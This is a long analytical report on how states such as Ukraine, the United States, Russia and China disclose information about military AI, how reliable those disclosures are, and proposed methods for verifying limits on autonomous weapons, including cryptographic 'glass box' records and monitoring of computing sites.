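Ukraine discloses more about some of its military AI than might be expected of a country at war. Its defence ministry has said that Avengers, a program that analyses video from drones and cameras, recognises about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. The founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from drone crews, told Reuters in 2024 that it had gathered two million hours of footage. Ukraine opened its battlefield data to its allies' AI models in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by Human Rights Watch.

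Ukraine has practical reasons for this publicity. It depends on foreign weapons and money, and few other countries can offer developers large amounts of recent combat footage. Publicity attracts companies that want to test their products and helps Ukrainian manufacturers sell drones as battle-proven. It also reassures taxpayers in allied countries that their money is buying something modern.

The figures Ukraine publishes suit these purposes, but outsiders can learn little about performance from them. Five of the 12,000 recognitions could be the same tank filmed by five drones. The ministry does not publish how often the program mistook tractors and burnt-out wrecks for tanks, or how many recognitions led to an attack. It also withholds the location of servers, the kinds of camouflage that defeat the software, and the orders on when a crew may let a drone choose its own target. Russia could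 exploit most of that information.

Companies fill some of the gaps with their own claims. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that its software is responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, but Ukraine has not published the figures needed to check this. Human Rights Watch lists the Ukrainian Saker Scout drone as an autonomous weapon based on a 2023 Forbes article. That article relied on the manufacturer's statement that the drone had attacked without human oversight on a small scale. The manufacturer knew the drone best but also had a commercial interest in promoting it.

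Ukraine has had no public equivalent of the Lavender testimony. This is poor evidence that its checks on AI targeting are better than Israel's, because Ukrainian soldiers who see the war as a fight for national survival have less reason to expose their own side, and martial law restricts what journalists may report about military operations.

### Secrecy and the call for a moratorium

In a briefing for UN talks in Geneva in June 2026, Human Rights Watch joined the Stop Killer Robots campaign in asking states for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had taken steps that include keeping unreliable or unlawfully collected data out of targeting systems, limiting the systems' speed and scale to what users can mentally handle, and ensuring that approval involves real deliberation. Human Rights Watch also wants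 immediate transparency about the role of AI in the use of force and its effects on civilians, and shared good practice on testing, auditing and review after attacks.

Armed forces have good reasons to resist disclosing some of this. Abraham reported that a book by Unit 8200's commander gave changing phones frequently as an example of behaviour that could raise a person's score. A militant who knew that would keep the same phone, or pass a suspicious one to somebody else. Publishing a limit on civilian deaths could be worse. If an army announced that it would accept five civilian deaths to kill a junior fighter, he could protect himself by staying close to six civilians. Details of the data would also help an enemy find informants and tapped lines. ARI warns that opponents can feed false data to a model or change their behaviour to mislead it.

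These arguments justify secrecy about a system's inputs, thresholds and weaknesses much better than secrecy about its overall use. Israel announced in November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it to bomb 12,000 targets. Disclosing how many of the software's suggestions its analysts had rejected, or the median time they spent on each suggestion, would reveal little more to Hamas.

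## How reliable the disclosures are, by type and by country

Governments and companies choose most of what outsiders learn about military AI. What they disclose may be true, but they have usually selected it for a reason, and that reason often indicates which way a statement is likely to err. For example, a state has reason to exaggerate if it wants to frighten a rival and to play things down if it fears a scandal.

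### When it pays to reveal a weapon

Some military advantages shrink once an enemy knows about them. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret so that the Soviets would not develop countermeasures. A spy ring revealed the secret, and the United States needed years to regain part of its advantage. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the case to explain why a state cannot deter a rival with a weapon the rival has never heard of, but may help the rival defeat the weapon by revealing it.

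Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal* (2020) that a state in a long peacetime rivalry may gain more by revealing such a capability to impress its rival now than by saving it as a surprise for a war that might never come. Earlier scholars mostly thought that states had little reason to reveal these capabilities. Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal one if it could replace it and if the rival would struggle to counter it.

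A rough inequality captures the argument. A state should reveal a capability if

D > p × u × V

where D is the political gain from revealing it, p is the chance that the rival then finds a countermeasure, V is the capability's value in a war, and u is the share of that value the state could not replace. With invented figures, let D be 20 and V be 100. If p is 0.8 and u is 0.9, the expected loss is 72, so the state should keep quiet. If p is 0.3 and u is 0.4, the expected loss is only 12, and the state should reveal what it has.

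Green and Long's 2017 article gives historical examples of a capability that was hidden and one that was revealed. Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet military command, exploited weaknesses that the Soviets could have fixed fairly easily, so the Americans kept it secret. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic. The interception method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist changing their procedures.

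Target-recognition software usually resembles Canopy Wing. An enemy who learned that it failed against vehicles under a certain kind of netting would hide its vehicles under it. A large fleet of cheap drones is closer to the second case, because a rival who knows that thousands are coming still has to shoot them down. The theory therefore predicts that governments will talk about how many drones they want and say little about how well the software works, which is roughly what they do. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discuss a further risk, that the technology will spread. This risk is particularly high for software because it is so easy to copy.

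A state can also reveal what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false information about how. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, similarly recommends that a navy make known that it can hit ships at a certain distance but withhold the technical data. Visible hardware can mislead even specialists, and targeting software has no visible form. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships, which carried their missiles and antennas in plain view, looked more formidable than American ships, which had better weapons inside their hulls.

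### Exaggeration, understatement and silence

Speakers have reason to exaggerate when they gain from being believed and their audience cannot check. They may overstate range, speed, numbers or autonomy to a rival, an export customer or a legislature with money to allocate. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, points to a less obvious motive in Chinese and Russian disclosures. A state may want its rivals to waste money on defences against a weapon they only partly understand.

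States benefit from understatement when the truth would bring blame, regulation or a hostile response. They have reason to understate error rates, civilian deaths and how much of a targeting decision they leave to software. A rising power that wants to calm its neighbours may also understate the size of its whole programme.

Silence is harder to interpret, because a ministry has a reason to hide even excellent test results. If it published them, an enemy might learn which system to counter first. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of bad results than it is in many markets, where buyers can assume that a seller who hides a test result has a bad one, because a seller with a good result would publish it.

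An official presenting a new drone wants rivals to believe that its software is formidable and critics to believe that a person keeps it under close control, so a single announcement may exaggerate on both points. The maker of the Kargu-2 drone made both kinds of claim, one after the other.

### Which disclosures are costly signals

Motive matters less when a false statement is expensive. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applies the theory of costly signals to AI. CSET describes four mechanisms:

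- tying hands, or making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a policy statement or a vote in an international body;
- sunk costs, which the sender pays at the start, for example by building facilities to test AI;
- instalment costs, which the sender will keep paying, as it would under continuing verification;
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but may recover over time, for example by investing in AI models that people can interpret more easily.

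Most diplomatic papers on autonomous weapons are weak evidence of what armed forces do. China could publish its description of "acceptable" weapons, and Israel its assurance that people remain involved, whether or not their troops complied, because outsiders would seldom find out. Directive 3000.09 constrains the Pentagon somewhat more, since the law requires officials to tell Congress when they change the directive or waive its senior review. The annual reports to Congress are also more credible than the diplomatic papers because officials have to keep producing them every year.

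Spending disclosures are harder to classify. An appropriation is better evidence than a budget request that a state is serious about drones, because the legislature has given up other uses for the money. But it is poor evidence that humans will stay in control, because a government that planned to let software choose targets would also need test ranges, and might need more of them.

Disclosures are often more persuasive when they hurt whoever makes them, as with Microsoft's admission about Israeli use of its cloud. Even these may be wrong, because people can be sincere but mistaken.

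### Replicator: a public promise with secret numbers

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator initiative. It was supposed to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems in several domains, such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months, or by the end of August 2025 at the latest. The systems would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to risk losing many of them.

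In *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history published in June 2026, Hicks and Sherman say they announced the general aim and timetable because they thought this would help to deter China and would push Congress, industry and the Pentagon's own bureaucracy to act. They withheld the details to stop China from stealing or countering the designs. This is close to what Green and Long would predict. China was paying attention, because within days its state television broadcast a programme about Replicator that featured a hologram of Hicks.

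The Pentagon eventually disclosed Replicator's cost, about $1 billion over two years, and some of its weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) lists four models that officials had confirmed, including the Switchblade 600 loitering munition and Anduril's Altius-600. The exact target and the number delivered stayed secret. Some executives at companies with Replicator contracts told The Washington Times (2025) that they did not know the target.

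One published figure was deliberately low. The explanatory statement for the 2024 defence spending law mentioned "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator. Hicks and Sherman write that the Pentagon and Congress had agreed to acknowledge only a rough total, smaller than the real one, because identifying the budget lines would have revealed too early which kinds of drone were coming first. The statement was true because it said "more than", but an analyst who used $200 million as the programme's budget for that year would have underestimated it.

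The main evidence about Replicator's results comes from T.S. Allen, who directed its first phase until June 2025. On 21 August he said at a public event that his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters", with "thousands more on contract" (DefenseScoop, *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*, 2025). According to Allen, the programme was on track when he left (Maher, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, 2025).

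That September, the Congressional Research Service cited one former official as saying that the Pentagon had fielded "only hundreds" by the summer. The official was presumably Allen, but his quoted remarks do not include the word "only", and he had left about two months before the deadline. The agency's January 2026 update still relied on a single former official. A jump from hundreds to several thousand in two months seems unlikely, but the public evidence does not rule it out.

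Later articles add less confirmation than their number suggests. The Washington Times interviewed a dozen people and concluded that Replicator seemed to have fielded only hundreds of systems, but both it and Responsible Statecraft cited the Congressional Research Service for the shortfall. DefenseScoop attributed the figure of hundreds to several current and former officials, which is somewhat better evidence, though the Pentagon would not confirm the figure.

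The Pentagon's replies did not include the number of systems Replicator had fielded. In June 2025 Hegseth told senators that the programme had made "enormous strides" towards fielding multiple thousands of systems. In late August a defence official told DefenseScoop that the administration was ensuring a "successful transition" of proven capabilities to the forces, but declined to discuss the programme's status, cost or progress. After The Washington Times published its article in November, the Pentagon told the newspaper that Replicator had moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

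The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative* (2025) examined whether the first systems could meet the needs of American forces in the Indo-Pacific. The office classified the report and has no redacted version, so the public can read little more than its title.

Replicator probably missed its deadline, by an unknown margin. Hicks and Sherman, who left office in January 2025, write that they cannot say whether it met its goal on time, and that it may have met it since. People involved who spoke to The Washington Times disagreed about the causes of any shortfall, blaming procurement rules, companies with unfinished products, wildfires in California and neglect by the new administration. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, an opinion article, also mentions technical faults and high prices.

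Hicks committed herself publicly by announcing a deadline for Replicator, but classifying the numbers made that commitment a much weaker signal, because an official risks little beyond bad press when nobody can prove she failed. Even a complete count of Replicator drones would not be a count of autonomous weapons, because the programme also included unarmed systems and others that may leave the final decision to an operator.

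### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia's Uran-9 is a tracked robot about the size of a small tank, armed with a 30-millimetre cannon and machine guns. An operator controls it by radio, supposedly from up to three kilometres away. In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, told a conference in St Petersburg how it had performed in Syria.

According to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*, Anisimov reported that the robot's average effective control range was only 300 to 500 metres among low-rise buildings. Operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The cannon had six firing delays and one complete failure, and the robot could fire only when stationary. Anisimov concluded that Russian combat robots of this kind could not yet do their jobs in conventional combat.

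The advertised range was therefore six to ten times what the operators achieved. The comparison is a little unfair if the three kilometres applied to open ground, because buildings obstruct radio signals. A buyer who expected to fight in towns would still have found the figure badly misleading.

Anisimov's account is unusually credible because he was criticising a weapon that his own ministry was developing. He had no obvious reason to invent failures, though a research institute can benefit from finding that more research is needed. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) treats the account as a candid admission but adds the caution "if true".

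Bendett also noticed that in an official test video, the Uran-9 fired its machine guns on the move but its cannon only when it had stopped. The test took place in a large field with few obstacles. Viewers could have asked about both before the robot went to Syria. Months after Anisimov's talk, Task & Purpose reported that the Russian army was adopting the robot anyway. Engineers may have fixed some of the faults by then, but the decision to adopt it does not show that they did.

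### A Chinese forecast about an American programme

Claims about China's own weapons are harder to test. Its forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so investigators have no battlefield wreckage or Syrian trial to study. Holmes describes the same problem with Chinese destroyers, which Chinese specialists sometimes liken to American ships with the Aegis combat system. Outsiders can hardly look inside the equipment in peacetime to check whether the comparison is fair.

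Some of the Chinese commentary on Replicator is easier to check. In August 2024 Hicks quoted public Chinese sources that called the programme "wishful thinking", "impossible to achieve" and "a fantasy". In January 2025 she said it was on track. If Allen's figure is a good guide, the Chinese commentators were closer to the truth about the deadline than Hicks. But "impossible" was too strong, because the Pentagon had ordered thousands of systems, and Hicks and Sherman note that Iran, Ukraine and Russia have since produced tens of thousands of cheap drones a month.

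The commentators had a motive to belittle an American programme aimed at China, and Hicks chose which of their remarks to quote. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how reliable Chinese official statements are in general, but it does show why readers should not dismiss a claim just because its source is hostile.

### How much a second report adds

The odds calculation used earlier for drone parts also shows why it matters whether two reports are independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that investigators put the odds that a new drone selects its own targets at 1 to 4. A witness then says that it does, and the investigators judge such testimony three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The table shows how much this report and a second one should change their estimate.

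| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One report, three times likelier if the claim is true | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| A second, independent report of equal strength | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| A second report that only repeats the first | 3 to 4 | 43% |

Many cases fall between the last two rows. A second journalist might interview the same witness but also see a photograph of the drone's control screen. If such a photograph is 1.5 times as likely to turn up when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 4.5 to 4, a probability of 53 percent.

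The multiplier also depends on the motive for the disclosure. If a manufacturer would have run the same advertisement whether or not its drone was autonomous, the multiplier is one, and the advertisement is not evidence of autonomy.

Repetition can make the evidence worse. Business Insider's article on the Uran-9 trials cited Defence Blog, so it was not a second observation of the robot. Business Insider also wrote that the control range was poor among "high-rise" buildings, whereas Defence Blog's current text and Bendett both have "low-rise". A reader who counted the article as separate confirmation would have been too confident in the account and might have picked up an error.

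### The main disclosures compared

The table shows the results of these tests for each country's disclosures. The last column is a judgement based on motives and known cases, so individual statements may be wrong in the opposite direction.

| State and subject | What it publishes | How specific it is | Who can check it | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: rules | Directive 3000.09 | Detailed on procedure | Congress, in part | Official summaries overstate human control |
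| United States: spending | Budget lines and contracts | Very detailed, apart from secret lines | Congress and auditors | AI totals too low; headline requests too high |
| United States: weapons in service | Targets and progress claims | Vague on numbers and performance | Congress and inspectors, mostly in secret | Progress too high |
| United States: use | Commanders' statements | General | Investigators with access to records | Errors understated |
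| China: rules | Diplomatic and white papers | Vague | Almost nobody outside | Restraint overstated |
| China: spending | Budget total and tender notices | Broad total, detailed notices | Outside analysts, while databases stay open | Spending too low; notices suggest too many working systems |
| China: weapons | Parades and official videos | Visible features only | Almost nobody in peacetime | Performance too high |
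| Russia: rules and spending | Geneva papers and part of the budget | Vague | Few outsiders | Restraint overstated; spending too low |
| Russia: weapons | Advertisements, videos and some technical papers | Sometimes precise | Ukraine, from wreckage | Performance too high |
| Israel: use | Descriptions of procedure, and denials | General | Witnesses and journalists, under censorship | Thoroughness of human checks overstated |
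| United Kingdom | Policy, project data and inquiries | Detailed on process, vague on use | Parliament and auditors | AI spending too low |
| France | Pledge, ethics opinion and budget annexes | Detailed on major equipment | Parliament and auditors | AI spending too low |
| India | Evaluation framework and a small AI budget | Vague on weapons | Parliament, in part | AI spending too low |
| Ukraine: use | Counts of recognised targets and footage | Precise totals without error rates | Allies with access to the data | Effectiveness too high |

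A specific figure is not necessarily an accurate one. Outsiders can check Ukraine's precise totals no better than Israel's general descriptions.

### Do democracies disclose more reliably?

There is a good case that democratic governments' disclosures are more reliable, because legislators, auditors, courts and reporters can expose false statements, which makes them riskier to issue. Outsiders know about Replicator's probable shortfall because a former official could discuss it in public, a research service for Congress could cite him, and a newspaper could interview a dozen people from the programme and the industry. A similar failure in China could easily have gone unreported.

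Critics can fairly reply that publishing more does not make disclosures more accurate. The Pentagon and Congress together published a figure for Replicator that they knew was incomplete. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials often cite a requirement for a human in the loop that American policy does not contain. A long document may also focus attention on the wrong issues. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, write that decision-support software, which the directive leaves out, has attracted little scrutiny in policy debates.

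The two test cases also fit poorly with the usual assumption that democracies disclose more. Anisimov, speaking in Russia, said how many times operators lost control of the Uran-9 and for how long. The Pentagon has not published comparable results for Replicator's drones or said how many it delivered, and some members of Congress have had trouble getting information about the programme. Israel is also a democracy, but it has a military censor.

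Counting exposed falsehoods would not show which state's disclosures are more reliable, because states differ in how many statements they make and how many of their falsehoods are exposed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a democracy makes 200 statements about its weapons, 20 of them false, and reporters expose ten. An autocracy makes 20 statements, eight of them false, and outsiders expose one. The democracy has ten times as many known falsehoods, although only 10 percent of its statements were false, compared with 40 percent of the autocracy's.

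Democracies' disclosures therefore have the clearest advantage in reliability on rules and spending, where outsiders can compare documents and legislators can demand corrections. The advantage is much smaller on the use of force, because democracies also keep most targeting records secret and may take years to admit their part in a strike, as the Dutch government did over Hawija.

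## Methods for verifying limits on autonomous weapons

No treaty limits autonomous weapons, so inspectors have nothing to verify yet. In November 2026 a review conference in Geneva failed to open negotiations on a binding treaty, because its rules require consensus and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will then decide whether to make it binding. If states do agree on limits, inspectors could count larger weapons fairly well, and might be able to establish, months after an attack, whether a person had ordered it. No known method would assure them in advance that a drone cannot choose its own targets.

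### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse unrestricted inspections because an inspector looking for banned weapons at a base may also learn how to attack it. Governments often blame the lack of arms control on the risk of secret cheating, an explanation Coe and Vaynman consider incomplete because a state could dispel that suspicion by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. An agreement therefore has to let inspectors see enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement.

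Coe and Vaynman express the first requirement in a bargaining model. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a state has no reason to cheat in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward the state would lose once the other side found out, G is the advantage the weapon would give it, and k is the cost of the effort. With invented values of 30 for S, 100 for G and 2 for k, monitoring must catch at least 19 percent of secret efforts if λ is 0.1, and at least 50 percent if λ is 0.2.

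Autonomous weapons probably have a high λ, because adding a targeting mode to an existing drone can take far less time than building a missile. The real requirement may be stricter than the model's, because in the model everyone learns of a new weapon as soon as it exists, while a software mode could stay hidden.

The second requirement limits how open a state can be. If inspectors could reach 50 percent only by reading a drone's source code, and the state could safely show them only enough for 30 percent, the two governments would have no workable agreement, even if both would benefit from one.

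Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several arms races. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without inspections. The great powers did agree to limit their largest warships, which spies could count without inspections.

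### How military AI compares with other technologies

Political scientists have since identified two properties of a technology that affect how severe the trade-off is. One is how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, because inspectors have to look more closely when the two are similar. The other is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it, because inspectors who examine something found on every base will learn a good deal unrelated to the agreement.

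A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but states keep nuclear work apart from most other military activity, so inspectors learn little about tanks or aircraft. Drones, cyber weapons and modern space technology also have both civilian and military uses, but they are closely tied to other military activity, so inspectors could learn much more. States have agreed very few limits on them.

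Military AI can be hard to tell apart from civilian AI. The same image-recognition model can count lorries for a traffic survey or find them for a drone, and armed forces use AI in everything from payroll to targeting. Autonomous weapons add a further difficulty because the permitted version may also be a weapon. Inspectors would then have to distinguish one military setting from another on the same drone.

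The prospects are worse for some systems than for others. A navy has few very large uncrewed submarines, and they are hard to mistake for civilian products, so a limit on their number might work. A limit on small quadcopters would be much harder to check. Software that recommends targets at a headquarters may be the hardest to check, because an inspector could hardly examine it without learning about the informants and intercepted calls that supply its data.

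If states can't verify limits on which weapons a rival owns, they may do better to limit how it uses them. Others can observe some effects of an attack, though only after the damage is done. The most developed proposal for autonomous weapons takes this approach, but it also relies on more traditional inspections.

### Counting weapons, watching tests and inspecting control stations

Altmann recommends inspections of bases and observation of manoeuvres, preferably by an international organisation rather than rival states. These visits could confirm how many armed drones of each declared type were present. The strongest objection is that these counts would not show which drones could attack autonomously, and could miss a few thousand small quadcopters stored in an ordinary, undeclared warehouse.

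A count of attacks is more useful if inspectors also count operators. Suppose a unit has ten operators, and each needs at least 30 seconds to assess a target. Together they could approve at most 20 separate attacks a minute, so 60 in one minute would need an explanation. Altmann lists similar warning signs, such as reactions that seem too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could control. A commander might have an innocent explanation, such as having approved a whole column of vehicles at once.

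In a witnessed test, inspectors could pick a drone from a store, send it over dummy targets and tell the operator not to approve an attack. They could then jam the radio link to see whether the drone broke off. A pass would prove only that this drone, with the software it had that day, waited for a command in those conditions. But software can be written to detect a test and behave differently. In 2015, regulators exposed Volkswagen for selling diesel cars that detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. A realistic test would also show a rival how well the drone's sensors worked.

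Undeclared tests may be better evidence. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) expect that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive trials in autonomous mode, and that a state would struggle to hide large-scale trials. This argument is somewhat weaker now because a state at war can test new software in combat, as Russia appears to have done in Ukraine.

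Inspectors could also visit control stations and check the data links to the weapons. They would look for enough screens, controls and trained staff for people to make the decisions, and for a link that could carry usable video. The state would struggle to explain why a unit had hundreds of armed drones and no means of commanding them in flight. But a working link proves only that a person could have made the decision. Armies would also be very reluctant to show the link to a rival, because details of its frequencies and encryption could help an enemy jam it.

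### Gubrud and Altmann's proposed convention

Gubrud and Altmann, both members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed a convention that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. Its parties would promise not to develop, test, produce, stockpile, deploy, transfer or use weapons that can select and engage targets autonomously. An accountable person would have to select the target and decide to attack it every time a robotic weapon uses force, lethal or not.

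Gubrud and Altmann propose that each state make violations a crime under its own law, declare any autonomous weapons it plans to destroy, and require soldiers and citizens to report breaches. An international organisation would handle consultations, inspections and investigations. An independent body of campaigners and researchers would also monitor compliance, as one already does for landmines and cluster munitions.

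The convention would exempt some defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles or shells faster than a person could react. To qualify, a system would have to protect a place or vehicle with people in it, operate under human supervision, leave time for a human decision wherever possible, and never attack people autonomously. The definitions could also exclude simple automatic devices such as mines and heat-seeking missiles.

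The standard for human control is very demanding. An operator might have to take one unmistakable action to select a target and another to start the attack. The commander would need enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on target recognition or any other machine assessment, and would otherwise have to hold fire. Armies that use software to find targets would strongly resist this rule. It could also be unworkable for some sensors, because few people can interpret raw radar data.

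To check compliance, states would keep a record of every engagement. The record would include the video and other data shown to the operator, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and commander. Each state would keep its records secret at first, but a cryptographic commitment would prevent it from changing them later.

The commitment relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. A common one, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit code. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same code or to reconstruct a video from it. A state that hands over the code has therefore committed itself to one version of the record without revealing it. If the record were very short, such as "approved" or "not approved", a rival could hash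 both possibilities and see which code matched. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it would prevent this.

A device on the control console would store the hash with the time of the attack command. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because its design would be open to everyone, and the stored pair a "use of force identifier". The console would immediately send the identifier over the radio link to a second glass box on the weapon, which would also record the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data. Inspectors would periodically collect the codes and check that nobody had tampered with the boxes.

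### One disputed strike

An invented case shows how the scheme would work. A drone from State A destroys a lorry on a mountain road, killing six people. State B alleges that the drone chose the lorry by itself. According to State A, this is what happened:

| Time | Event | What the equipment stores |
|---|---|---|
| 14:06:31 | The operator selects the lorry | Video and controls, in State A's own record |
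| 14:06:40 | The operator orders the attack | Hash and time, in the console's glass box |
| 14:06:41 | The identifier reaches the drone | A copy, in the drone's glass box |
| 14:06:43 | The drone launches a missile | Launch time and a hash of the drone's data, in its glass box |

Inspectors collect the hashes on a routine visit the next month. Six months later, when the details no longer matter to the fighting, the international organisation asks for the full record. It recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one. It then checks that the order came before the launch and that the drone had received the identifier, which would show that the two were in contact. Finally, it watches the video.

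If the drone's box gave the launch time as 14:06:38, the order at 14:06:40 could not have caused the launch. If the hashes did not match, State A would have either altered the record or damaged the file. A missing identifier would be more ambiguous, because jamming could have cut the link just after the order arrived. The clocks would also have to agree closely. If they could be off by five seconds relative to each other, inspectors could not tell which of two events three seconds apart came first.

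If everything matched, State B would have good evidence that someone at the console had ordered the attack. The video would also show what the operator could see during the nine seconds between selection and order. Outsiders almost never get this information about a real strike. State B still could not tell from the record whether the attack was lawful, because that might depend on what the commander knew from other sources.

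The most serious weakness is that a hash cannot show that a record was true, only that nobody has changed it since the equipment sealed it. State A could let software issue the commands and feed the recorder a fake video of an operator. AI has made such videos much easier to fabricate since 2013, though a sealed camera installed by the inspectors would make this deception harder. State A could also use an unregistered drone with no glass box and deny responsibility. Investigators might then have to rely on wreckage, as they do now.

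Gubrud and Altmann write that anyone who stole the collected codes would get only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, but the time stamps could reveal how often a force attacked and when it was busiest, so the organisation would need to protect the time stamps or collect them after a delay.

Altmann's 2024 update to the scheme would let states send the codes through a secure national server between inspections, and let the organisation select records at random as well as investigate complaints. The organisation would probably not have to wait much longer than a year to see a full record. Drones that destroy themselves in an attack would first send their data to the control station. This would fail if jamming had already cut the link, and armies have most reason to use autonomy when the link is cut.

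Altmann expects the scheme's cost to be small because armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. But it is still a concept, and he calls for simulations, hardware trials and a systematic study of ways to cheat.

### Monitoring large computing sites

States could also try to control military AI where developers train it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes how inspectors could check the models, data and code at sites that use thousands of advanced chips for months. A state would declare what its chips were doing, and inspectors would use six largely independent layers of evidence to check the declaration and look for undeclared sites.

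Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of them technical. Chips could keep logs of their own work, devices on the network could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could measure physical signs such as electricity use. The three human layers are protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Ideally, each layer would be enough on its own, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat without being caught. Baker and colleagues think that the human layers could start fairly soon, but that states could probably get round the technical ones until engineers have done much more work.

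Two papers develop parts of this plan. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies cryptographic commitments to a whole data centre. An inspector would hash and time-stamp all the data entering and leaving, and the owner would later have to show that its declared work matched the hashes. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, including periods when training was disguised as running a model for users. Monitoring a site with thousands of chips, which its owner may be trying to disguise, would be much harder than measuring one chip in a laboratory.

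If the technology worked, it could show whether a state had trained a very large model on weapons data, but it would be a poor way to limit autonomous drones because the software in a drone can be small. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Suppose their threshold is 3,000 chips running for 90 days, or 270,000 chip-days, and an engineer can train a model to recognise vehicles on eight chips in a week. That is 56 chip-days, or about 1/5,000 of the threshold. Measurement error at a large site would hide that much training, and the engineer could do it in an office instead.

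The layers carry over to a drone unevenly:

| Layer | Could it help to verify limits on small drones? |
|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Possibly, if every drone had a special chip that both sides trusted |
| Network taps | Not in their usual form, because a drone may have only one AI chip; a recorder on its radio link would be closer to a glass box |
| Sensors that measure power and similar signals | Very unlikely, because small programs disappear in the margin of error |
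| Whistleblowers | Yes for a practice across a large force, but much less for a single attack |
| Interviews | As with whistleblowers, if soldiers could speak safely |
| National intelligence | Yes for orders, tests and large programmes, but rarely for the setting on one drone |

Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about verification that relies on people when the use of AI is small-scale, because a violation might need only a few participants. That concern is reasonable for a secret laboratory, but an army that gave autonomous drones to dozens of units would have to involve programmers, trainers, technicians and crews, any of whom might disclose the violation.

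A trusted chip could in theory enforce limits on a weapon as well as keep records. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses putting such devices in military systems. If a device only verified what the weapon was doing, the weapon's owner could stop the verification and break the agreement at any time. The agreement might still last if both sides wanted it and could respond in kind. A device that enforced the rules would give a stronger guarantee, because it could block a forbidden attack. But few commanders would accept a device designed partly to satisfy their enemy, especially if a hidden flaw might disable their weapons in a war.

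### Changing the software after an inspection

A technician could install an autonomous attack mode on a drone as soon as inspectors left, so many sceptics conclude that limits on autonomous weapons are unverifiable. Altmann quotes a US government commission on AI that called arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but also recommended looking for technical ways to verify it. Nuclear inspectors could measure neutrons to tell two missiles apart, but Fujimoto and Benz do not think research into the inner workings of AI models can yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

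As sceptics point out, an inspection cannot guarantee what a drone will do later. Gubrud and Altmann agree, so they want to check attacks after they happen. A state that changed the software after an inspection would still have to produce a record of each later attack. Each record could include a hash of the software running at the time. If a trusted chip produced that hash, inspectors could tell whether the software had changed since their visit without reading the new version.

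Inspectors could also check only a sample of the records. Suppose a state records 1,000 attacks in a year, 20 of them autonomous, and the records of those 20 would fail a check. If the organisation chose 50 records at random, it would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one violation, rising to about 88 percent with 100 records. Both figures exceed the 50 percent needed in the second example from the bargaining model, though the state would keep at least 90 percent of its records private. The calculation does not cover attacks that the state never recorded.

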